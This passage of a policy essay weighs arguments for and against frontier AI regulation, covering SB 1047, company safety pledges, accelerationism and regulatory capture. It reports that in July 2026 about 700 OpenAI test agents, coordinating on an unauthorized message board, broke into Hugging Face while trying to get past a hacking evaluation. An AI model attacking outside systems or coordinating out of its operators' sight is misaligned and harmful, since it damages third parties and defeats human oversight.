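Such tests turned out to be hard to design for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company had applied stricter safeguards to some models in May 2025 as a precaution.

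The evidence on hacking is much clearer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models, while trying to get past a hacking evaluation. OpenAI let two employees of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate on site for a total of six days. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

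This incident closely resembles the accident that Bengio and colleagues had described. The agents tried to succeed at a test in ways its operators did not want, and they were skilled enough to harm an outside company. It also looks like marginal risk in Casado's sense, because nobody had ordered the attack, whereas security policy has long dealt with human attackers.

Five months later, Britain's AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated company network. In April 2026, a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. The new network had stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the new network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had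 failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

An ordinary customer could not expect the same result against a real company, because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Testing without safeguards is still useful because, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, it estimates what an attacker could do after stealing a model or getting around its restrictions.

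The speed of the change weakens the evidence-first position more than any single result does. The institute's models went from a weak network to a hardened one in less than eight months. SB 1047 took about that long to go from introduction to veto, so legislators who wait for proof may have little time to act on it.

Even so, the 2026 evidence supports only part of the first premise. It shows that models can carry out serious cyberattacks and sometimes do so without being asked. Neither case involved mass casualties or provided much evidence about the risk of extinction.

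### Why companies might take too much risk

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, which gives it a reason to underinvest in preventing catastrophes. If releasing a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected cost to society is $1 billion. But a developer worth $100 billion has an expected loss of at most $100 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worth buying for society but not for the company.

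Competition also discourages caution, because a careful company loses time. Bengio and colleagues warned that without research breakthroughs, developers would have to choose between creating unsafe systems and falling behind rivals who accepted more risk. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and asked large companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

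William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, published in August 2024, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had demanded that departing staff give up the right to criticize it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained at the company.

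These accounts come from people who had fallen out with the company, though they knew it from the inside. The early release in India is the most useful evidence because it is specific, but it doesn't prove that competition caused the breach of procedure. Saunders and Kokotajlo stressed that none of the incidents had led to a catastrophe, which they attributed to the weakness of current systems.

Opponents could answer that developers could already be held liable for harm. Kohler and Klaus pointed out that the common law of torts requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others. In their view, SB 1047 would mostly have clarified how to meet that duty. This weakens the claim that developers face no consequences, but it also weakens the opposite complaint from Casado, who told Brice that the bill's liability rule departed from decades of software policy.

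But tort law does not solve the $1 trillion problem, because courts award damages after the harm, and a bankrupt company cannot pay them. Fear of losing customers gives companies a strong reason to fix faults that customers notice, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that will probably never happen.

### The White House commitments

Companies had already promised to take many of the precautions that advocates wanted. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, including to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their systems could do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation covered the same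 issues.

To find out how well the companies had done, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. The results varied a lot:

- The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%.
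- On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to fit the scores it reports for individual companies.)
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92%, but many passed simply because they made no such products.

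A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some commitments also made little sense for some signatories, such as companies that mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to check whether companies kept them.

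The scores are also some evidence against the idea that competition leads companies to break their promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. So the companies facing the most competition had the best record, though they may only have documented their actions better.

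Disclosure was patchy even among leading developers. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, was a single vague sentence. It did not make clear whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding promises, and four more joined later. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and to explain what it would do if a model reached that level. If they could not keep the risk below that threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) says the companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to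 publish their frameworks.

Many missed the deadline or published something incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, said that month that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Some later caught up, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks, including Meta and xAI. Six had published nothing, including Mistral and the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

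Twelve of the twenty companies wrote the framework they had promised. That is a mixed record on the easiest part of the promise, since a company can write a framework without giving up any revenue. Competition would make the pledge to withhold a dangerous model harder to keep.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had made a similar pledge before Seoul. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic pledged to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

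In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pause commitment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, summarizes the company's main reason as a collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

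Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its promise, which is the best evidence that voluntary promises give way under competition. But a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, and the company kept all the safeguards it already had. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They added that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

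Anthropic's experience also shows that voluntary policies can change how companies act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

In 2024, advocates wanted to make such promises binding without changing their content. Senator Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as a law that "codifies commitments" the largest companies had already made. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought the main difference was that developers would have to show the public that they were keeping their word. In a column that Wiener's staff helped to place, Bengio (2024, *Yoshua Bengio*) argued that legal duties would "level the competitive playing field". Caution would no longer put a company at a disadvantage, at least against rivals under the same law.

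Some companies were not taking these precautions, and those that were could stop. That is a fairly good answer to opponents who might ask what a law would add.

### Rules before a disaster

Advocates often compared AI with other regulated industries. In their letter, the four professors credited the safety of aircraft and medicines to deliberate effort by industry and government, and blamed looser supervision for the failures at Boeing. The comparison shows that regulation can make dangerous technology safer. It is less useful for deciding when to regulate, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from investigating crashes, while safety advocates wanted AI rules before the first catastrophe, when nobody knew exactly what would cause it.

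They accepted this difficulty but argued that waiting would be worse. Bengio and colleagues thought the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". That is plausible for irreversible harm, but it depends on how burdensome the preparation is and whether it works.

On cost, Bengio stressed that SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most startups would be exempt. Anthropic later provided better evidence from practice, reporting that it had introduced its stricter safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs". This is one well-funded company's account of one level of protection, and Anthropic warned that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Security against the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

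It is less clear whether such rules work. Critics of SB 1047 argued that compulsory audits would lock an immature field into practices that nobody had shown to be the best. Kohler and Klaus thought audits could instead help standards develop. Rules with automatic triggers have another weakness. Anthropic's own policy required it to adopt expensive safeguards or pause once a model crossed a threshold, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. A legal trigger would create the same incentive unless someone outside the company ran the tests.

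### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru, and a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that talk of catastrophe distracted people from present harms. If they were right, a bill about catastrophic risk could also do damage by drawing attention away from those harms, even if its rules cost little to follow.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument and tested its steps. Critics claimed that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turned politicians toward future problems. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction had caused the increase, and thought the success of ChatGPT explained both the money and the fear. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works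 at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter.)

Bengio and colleagues replied that society must deal with both kinds of harm and that the two often share causes and solutions. A duty to report incidents, for instance, could reveal discrimination as well as sabotage. Legislators were also considering plenty of other bills. According to Brice, Song counted about 120 federal AI proposals in the year to December 2024, and 600 more in 45 states.

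A count of bills does not show how much effort legislators spent on each one, and SB 1047 took up a lot. The charge that concern about catastrophe reduced action on present harms remains unproven, because nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### Which rules would have reached the 2026 attack

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of danger, but whether a particular rule would have prevented it depends on details that few people discussed in 2024.

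Much of the public debate was about testing models before release. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered it, though rules on training and internal use could have. Two years earlier, the *Science* paper had recommended one such rule, which would give outside auditors deep access to a frontier model from the start of its development.

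A rule may cover a model without making it safe. OpenAI's safeguards failed during the tests, and a law requiring a safety plan might have produced the same plan. By early 2026 California had started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and the attack happened anyway. This failure shows that publishing a framework is not enough, but the requirement may still be useful, since nobody knows how many accidents it prevented.

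Other rules would have helped mainly after the incident. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' investigations. OpenAI chose to invite investigators in this case. A legal requirement would make less willing companies do the same, and other developers could learn from the results.

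The British test results strengthen the case for security requirements on model weights, the area where companies had shown the least progress on their White House promises. The institute removed the models' safeguards, so its findings bear most directly on what would happen if someone stole a model. The results cannot show how much a rule on safeguards would reduce the risk, because the test did not measure how well the safeguards work.

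### Government's competence

Safety advocates themselves raised some of the best-known doubts about state expertise. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could quickly build the expertise needed to evaluate AI, and that regulators would need far more money and talent than almost any current plan would give them.

They proposed putting the burden of proof on developers, who would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Officials would set the limits, hire experts to check the argument and hold the developer liable if its claims proved false. This takes less expertise than finding every fault themselves, but officials who cannot evaluate a model will also struggle to spot a bad argument about it.

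SB 1047 relied on developers to assess their own risks. In one column, Bengio praised this approach but also insisted that society must not let corporations "grade their own homework". These positions conflict unless someone else checks the companies' assessments. The bill did provide for outside audits, whistleblower protections and penalties, so the state would not have had to rely entirely on what companies reported.

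In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct". These lawmakers had relevant expertise and could not easily be dismissed as opponents of all regulation.

Since then governments have shown that they can test frontier models. The AI Security Institute consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when building its simulated networks, and found a jump in the models' ability that matters for national policy. The American center has also tested many models, but it still lacked a permanent leader in November 2026. Competence therefore depends a good deal on which government is in charge and how it treats its experts.

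Testing is also easier than deciding what to do with the results. The British institute could measure whether a model got into a network. A regulator responsible for biological risk would face the uncertainty that Anthropic described, in which a model passes the quick tests and a laboratory trial is inconclusive. It would then have to decide whether to restrict the model without knowing whether it was harmful.

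## The accelerationists' case against oversight

Accelerationists doubted that officials could regulate AI well and saw little reason to try. They made their case in blog posts and manifestos, most of them written before SB 1047. They argued that delaying AI would lead to deaths and lost wealth, and that the danger comes from how people use AI, which the law already covers. They also argued that AI is safer when many people control it than when a few do, that China will not wait for American rules, and that rules written early will address the wrong problem. In their view, large companies ask for safety rules because the rules keep out competitors.

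### Effective accelerationism

A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced effective accelerationism in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computing startup. In July 2022 he published the theory behind the movement in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which he signed as beff.

Jezos starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter rearranges itself when energy flows through it. He infers that the universe favors arrangements that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. Living things do this, and intelligence helps them do it better by letting them find patterns that lead to resources. He argues that companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete in the same way, and that capitalism directs resources to the ones that are useful to civilization.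 He concludes that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence and that people should help speed it up.

Jezos applies a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher to regulation. As Jezos summarizes it, a population's average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose companies that make up half of an industry grow by 2% a year and the rest grow by 10%. Average growth starts at 6% and rises, at first by about 0.16 percentage points a year, because the faster companies' share of the industry increases. If a regulator pushes every company into the same practices and they all grow by 6%, the average stays at 6%. Jezos fears that heavy regulation of AI would suppress variety in this way.

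Fitness here means only the rate of growth, and a company that sells something harmful can grow quickly. The argument also needs a reason why people should want what the universe favors. In a comment under the post, one reader told a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death would return nutrients to the ecosystem. If resisting the universe were futile, as supporters sometimes answer, a movement to help it along would be unnecessary.

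Jezos's better argument, which does not depend on physics, is that officials see only part of what is going on, rely on simple models of it and cannot predict the effects of their rules. He also argues that if the people at the top are corrupt or mistaken, everyone below them suffers. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar case against central planning, and Marc Andreessen of a16z relies on Hayek too.

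*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) lists Jezos first among the movement's "patron saints". But Jezos says he has no particular allegiance to biological life and expects intelligence to move to other materials, while Andreessen insists that the machines work for humanity. Andreessen's version was much easier for politicians to use.

### The cost of delay

In the manifesto, published in October 2023, Andreessen names three sources of economic growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. AI, he writes, could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls these preventable deaths "a form of murder".

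He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. By that figure, if a delay destroys $100 billion of value, the developer loses $2 billion and everyone else loses $98 billion. Safety advocates had pointed out that a developer does not bear all the losses from a catastrophe. Nordhaus's estimate suggests that it doesn't collect all the benefits of success either, so a company left to itself may be too cautious in some ways and too reckless in others.

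Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the worry about delay. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) points to a century of gains in life expectancy large enough to outweigh both world wars.

But Andreessen counts only the lives lost by delaying AI. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of social and economic harm from technology. A delay can also save lives. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, and a safety test delays it by three months, so 250,000 people die whom it would have saved. If the test lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 32,000, it saves more lives on average than are lost to the delay.

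An accelerationist can answer that nobody knows whether a test lowers the chance by that much, and that such arithmetic would justify delaying almost anything. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and the country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm without waiting for proof. He says its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, though legal historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s.

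The example is a fair warning that caution can do great harm when nobody weighs its downsides. It applies best to the bans and long pauses that some people proposed in 2023, and hardly at all to Biden's executive order, which did not require anyone to wait for approval.

### Punishing misuse

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) rejects the claims that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality, but accepts that it will help bad people do bad things.

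Marc Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it wants nothing because it is not alive. He also asks what observation would prove the fear wrong, and complains that believers mostly reply that nobody can show it won't happen.

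On misuse, Andreessen notes in the essay, which a16z published in June 2023, that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing terrorism are already crimes. He says he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that is legal, and that if someone finds one, legislators can ban it. He also wants defenders to use AI to prevent crimes, for example in cyberdefense and in the search for terrorists. To counter fake videos, he recommends cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is genuine.

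Regulating harmful uses of AI was the most practical alternative to the safety advocates' proposals because it needed no new agency and left developers alone. Andrew Ng took this approach when he favored a law on deepfake pornography over SB 1047.

Punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die or escape detection, and it comes too late for the victims of a pandemic. Governments therefore control explosives and dangerous pathogens as well as outlawing murder. Andreessen replies that AI isn't like plutonium, because anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He concludes that only a world government that monitored every computer could stop it.

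His reply holds for small models and for those already published, but it didn't hold for frontier models in 2024. Training one took a huge cluster of specialized chips that few companies could afford, and officials could find those companies without spying on anyone's laptop. That may change. Buterin (2025) guesses in *d/acc* that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

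Andreessen's dismissal of the idea that AI has goals has held up less well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were not alive, and nobody had told them to attack, but they pursued an objective through another company's computers, whether or not they "wanted" anything. The incident is the kind of observation Andreessen asked for, at least as evidence that systems can act against their operators' intentions, though not that they will try to kill anyone.

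In notes on a copy of the essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out an inconsistency. Andreessen promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion, but treats AI as mere code whenever someone suggests it might behave badly.

### The argument for open weights

Accelerationists feared above all that a few companies or officials would control AI. Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He again followed Hayek, reasoning that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, so many independent developers would discover more than any central authority could.

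Open weights serve this purpose by letting outside researchers study a model directly, without the developer's permission. They also let startups and universities adapt a model without paying to train their own. Users can keep running the model if the developer changes its policies or a government pressures the developer, so nobody can quietly alter the model's answers. And any powerful model available to criminals is also available to the people defending against them.

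The last point depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model. The case for openness is stronger for software than for biology. A software company can use AI to find a flaw and send every customer a fix within hours, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast, and an attacker needs only one pathogen that works. AI may also be better at manipulating people than at protecting them from manipulation, since a developer can easily measure whether someone clicked or paid but not whether they decided wisely.

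Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models are not safe either, because a spy may steal one and outside researchers then cannot study the stolen model. However, a theft gives the model to only one group, rather than permanently to everyone as publication does.

Buterin's objection is more troubling because he shares the accelerationists' fear of concentrated power. He argues that if many people hold technology that makes attack easy, everyone will be in constant danger, and eventually someone will offer protection and use the opportunity to take permanent control. Spreading the technology widely could therefore lead to the dictatorship it was supposed to prevent.

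Open weights also spread the use of AI more than its production. A startup that builds on a Meta model does not control whether Meta publishes the next one.

People who fear concentrated power don't necessarily favor speed, either. In 2023 Buterin asked his followers on three platforms to choose between a monopoly on a technology too dangerous for everyone to have and a ten-year delay. They voted overwhelmingly for the delay, whoever the monopolist was. Followers of a cryptocurrency founder aren't representative of the public, but they are the kind of people accelerationists hoped to win over.

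### China

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He thinks China's government sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and will export it through telecom networks, foreign loans and apps such as TikTok. Taking Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union as his model, he argues that the West should win the race by putting AI into its economy as fast as it can.

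Safety advocates replied that a race is dangerous for everyone if developers cannot control what they build. An American system that escapes control could harm Americans as easily as a Chinese one could. Speed can even help China if a hurried company neglects security and Chinese spies steal its models.

Neither reply refutes Andreessen's main point, that a country that slows down has no guarantee that others will. Buterin agrees that restraint is unstable in a free world because whoever cheats gets ahead, although he counts the limited spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far. He rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to gain a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits, and would prefer limits that bind everyone equally.

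The argument is also hard to reconcile with the case for open weights, since an American company that publishes a model gives it to China too. Accelerationists answered that China would get the technology anyway and that the world was better off building on American models. They may be right, but anyone who believes this cannot also say that keeping the technology from China justifies almost any sacrifice.

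Both sides could cite V3, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of 2024 and said had cost about $6 million to train. That figure covers only the final training run, not research or the purchase of chips. DeepSeek had still caught up quickly, which supports the claim that China would not wait. But it did so while the United States had almost no binding rules on AI models, so American regulation cannot have been the reason.

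### Rules written too early

DeepSeek also strengthened the argument about timing. Buterin disagreed with critics who called SB 1047 a threat to open source, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and even Meta's Llama 3 was probably below that. He thought the bill's main problem was that it was "overfitted to the present-day situation". Developers were learning to train strong models cheaply, and newer systems such as OpenAI's o1 did more of their computing when answering a question than in training. Within months of the veto, training cost had become a worse guide to what a model could do.

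Supporters of early rules could say that regulators can update thresholds. Some of them had suggested rules that would tighten or relax automatically as capabilities changed. A law can also set a general duty to take reasonable care and leave the details to courts, as liability law does.

These answers help, but each has a drawback that bothers accelerationists more than most people. Precise rules go out of date, while flexible ones give officials or judges more discretion. Someone who already distrusts the regulator will find that discretion as bad as an outdated rule. The dispute over timing therefore often depends on how much people trust the institutions that would update the rules.

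A legislature that waits for a disaster will know more about the danger when it acts, but it will write its law in a hurry, while voters are frightened. Accelerationists who fear government overreach therefore have some reason to prefer a modest law passed in calm conditions.

### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin accepted parts of both cases. According to Unchained, he complained that both sides had too many plans that gave a small group "extreme and opaque power". He proposed an alternative called d/acc, in which the "d" stands for decentralized, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. He argued that people should speed up technology in general but favor the kinds that protect more than they harm, and avoid handing control to a central authority.

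He agrees with the accelerationists that delay does great harm, and with the safety advocates that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new kind of mind that might overtake humanity's. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average. He also disputes Andreessen's history, arguing that new technology often fixes the problems of old technology, but that people have to make it happen. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it.

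The technologies he has in mind include indoor air filters, wastewater testing that detects epidemics early, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and mathematical proofs that software has no flaws. An air filter in a classroom, for example, protects children from natural and engineered viruses without giving anyone power over them.

Buterin explains the name d/acc by considering what the position would be without each of its three commitments. Without defense, it would be a decentralized e/acc, with the dangers of a world in which attack is easy. Without decentralization, it would rely on a central authority that may be the source of the danger. Without acceleration, it would give up the benefits of growth and let cheaters get ahead.

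The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from safety advocates, who argued that if AI surpasses people within a few years, there will be no time to build all these defenses, and someone must also slow down the dangerous work. Each generation of technology can repair the damage of the last only if people survive that damage.

In January 2025 he answered by naming the regulation he would support if the danger were close. He would begin with liability, mainly for users, since they decide what an AI does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that offer or develop AI. He also suggested making the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks liable for the resulting harm, to give them a strong reason to secure their equipment.

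If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the signers could not exempt an ally or punish a critic.

Buterin, whom many accelerationists respected, proposes a more drastic power than anything in SB 1047. It strains his own principles, because any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI. He calls both measures stopgaps. He considers the world's militaries the actors most likely to cause a disaster, and he doubts that ordinary regulation would reach them, because governments usually exempt their own militaries.

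The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* described Buterin's first essay as more nuanced than Andreessen's manifesto. The center later co-sponsored SB 1047, so its welcome of the essay suggests that the camps were not divided over optimism about technology.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the regulations that cover them to their own advantage. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described one way this happens. Some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a ban that also profited the bootleggers.

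Andreessen compares supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported national Prohibition. In his analogy, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source rivals. He said on a podcast that large companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without many lawyers (Fortune, 2023).

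He argues that the bootleggers usually win because the Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to prevent another financial crisis, but he says the big banks turned it to their advantage. Those banks are now much larger, but this does not prove that the law caused their growth, and large banks lobbied against much of Dodd-Frank.

Andreessen also suggests that some of the Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups or media outlets pay them to attack AI. A salary is a real incentive, but this stretches the model, because a researcher with a grant gains no protection from competitors. Jacobs noticed that one of the links Andreessen offered as proof led to a Stanford report that described AI's benefits as well as its risks.

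The model concerns motives, so it cannot show that a rule is bad. Closing shops on Sunday might have been good policy even though bootleggers liked it. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough. The model does predict that large AI companies will support binding rules, especially rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford, and this prediction can be tested against the record.

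### How the AI companies behaved

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, provided the best evidence for the prediction. In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. OpenAI was then the market leader, and a license is the classic barrier to entry.

The details weaken the case a little. OpenAI proposed exempting companies and open-source projects below a high threshold from licenses and audits. Altman also changed course as politics and competition changed, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that it would be "disastrous" to require companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model.

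At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in July 2024, J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, said that the executives who warned Congress about terrible dangers often ran companies that were already ahead. He worried that rules passed under their pressure would help those companies and not American consumers. Four days later, Trump chose Vance as his running mate.

By then the fight over SB 1047 was under way, and most of the large companies opposed the bill, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. So did a16z and Y Combinator. The companies' opposition suggests that most of the leading developers did not expect the bill to benefit them.

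Defenders of the capture theory can argue that these companies wanted a different rule, and they may be right. OpenAI said it preferred federal regulation, and a company may expect more influence in Washington than over a bill somebody else has written. But if both support for regulation and opposition to it count as evidence of capture, the theory no longer predicts anything.

Anthropic's position is harder to explain as an attempt to create a barrier to entry, since a company with that aim would have had little reason to ask for a weaker bill. In July 2024 it declined to support SB 1047 as written and asked for amendments, several of which reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned a rival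 developer, xAI, supported the bill more plainly.

### Sacks attacks Anthropic

The charge returned in October 2025, after one of Anthropic's founders published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was damaging startups.

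Amodei replied a week later. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, the narrower law California passed in 2025, and that the law exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense.

The exemption answers the specific charge well, since a law can hardly crush companies it does not cover, but it doesn't rule out every commercial motive. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, and a law that made its larger rivals adopt practices it already follows would cost Anthropic less than it cost them. That would give it an advantage over Google, Meta and OpenAI without hurting startups. Anthropic drafted its own federal bill in 2026, so its motives remained in question.

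Sacks never showed that the warnings were insincere. Amodei had written about catastrophic risks as a researcher at Google, years before Anthropic had a product to sell.

### Which rules favor large companies

Compliance often has a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more revenue. A $2 million legal bill is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $5 million. So a rule's effect on competition depends more on its design than on who supports it.

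| Rule | Likely effect on competition |
|---|---|
| A license for every developer | Strongly favors large companies, which can pay the lawyers and survive the wait |
| A license only above a high threshold | Leaves small companies alone but can protect today's leaders from the next challenger |
| Testing and reporting only above a high threshold | Costs the largest developers most and gives them little protection |
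| Liability for what others do with a published model | Discourages open weights, which startups and universities depend on |
| Rules on particular uses, such as medical advice | Burdens many small companies, because most startups build products on other people's models |

SB 1047 was mainly a testing bill with a high threshold, so the simple version of the capture argument did not fit it. Accelerationists had a better version: startups that never came near the threshold depended on Meta's free models, and would have lost them if the bill had made Meta stop publishing. How likely Meta was to stop depends on what the bill required of it after someone else modified one of its models.

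The table's last row shows a problem with the accelerationists' position. They wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than models, but a rule on frontier models affects perhaps a dozen rich companies, while rules on uses can affect thousands of startups. Existing laws already apply to those startups, though, and Andreessen wanted few new ones.

A legislature might also lower the threshold later, perhaps at the request of companies already above it, or leave it unchanged while ordinary developers grow large enough to reach it. This is a sound argument for watching such laws closely and setting good thresholds, but not against having a law.

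### Little Tech and its investors

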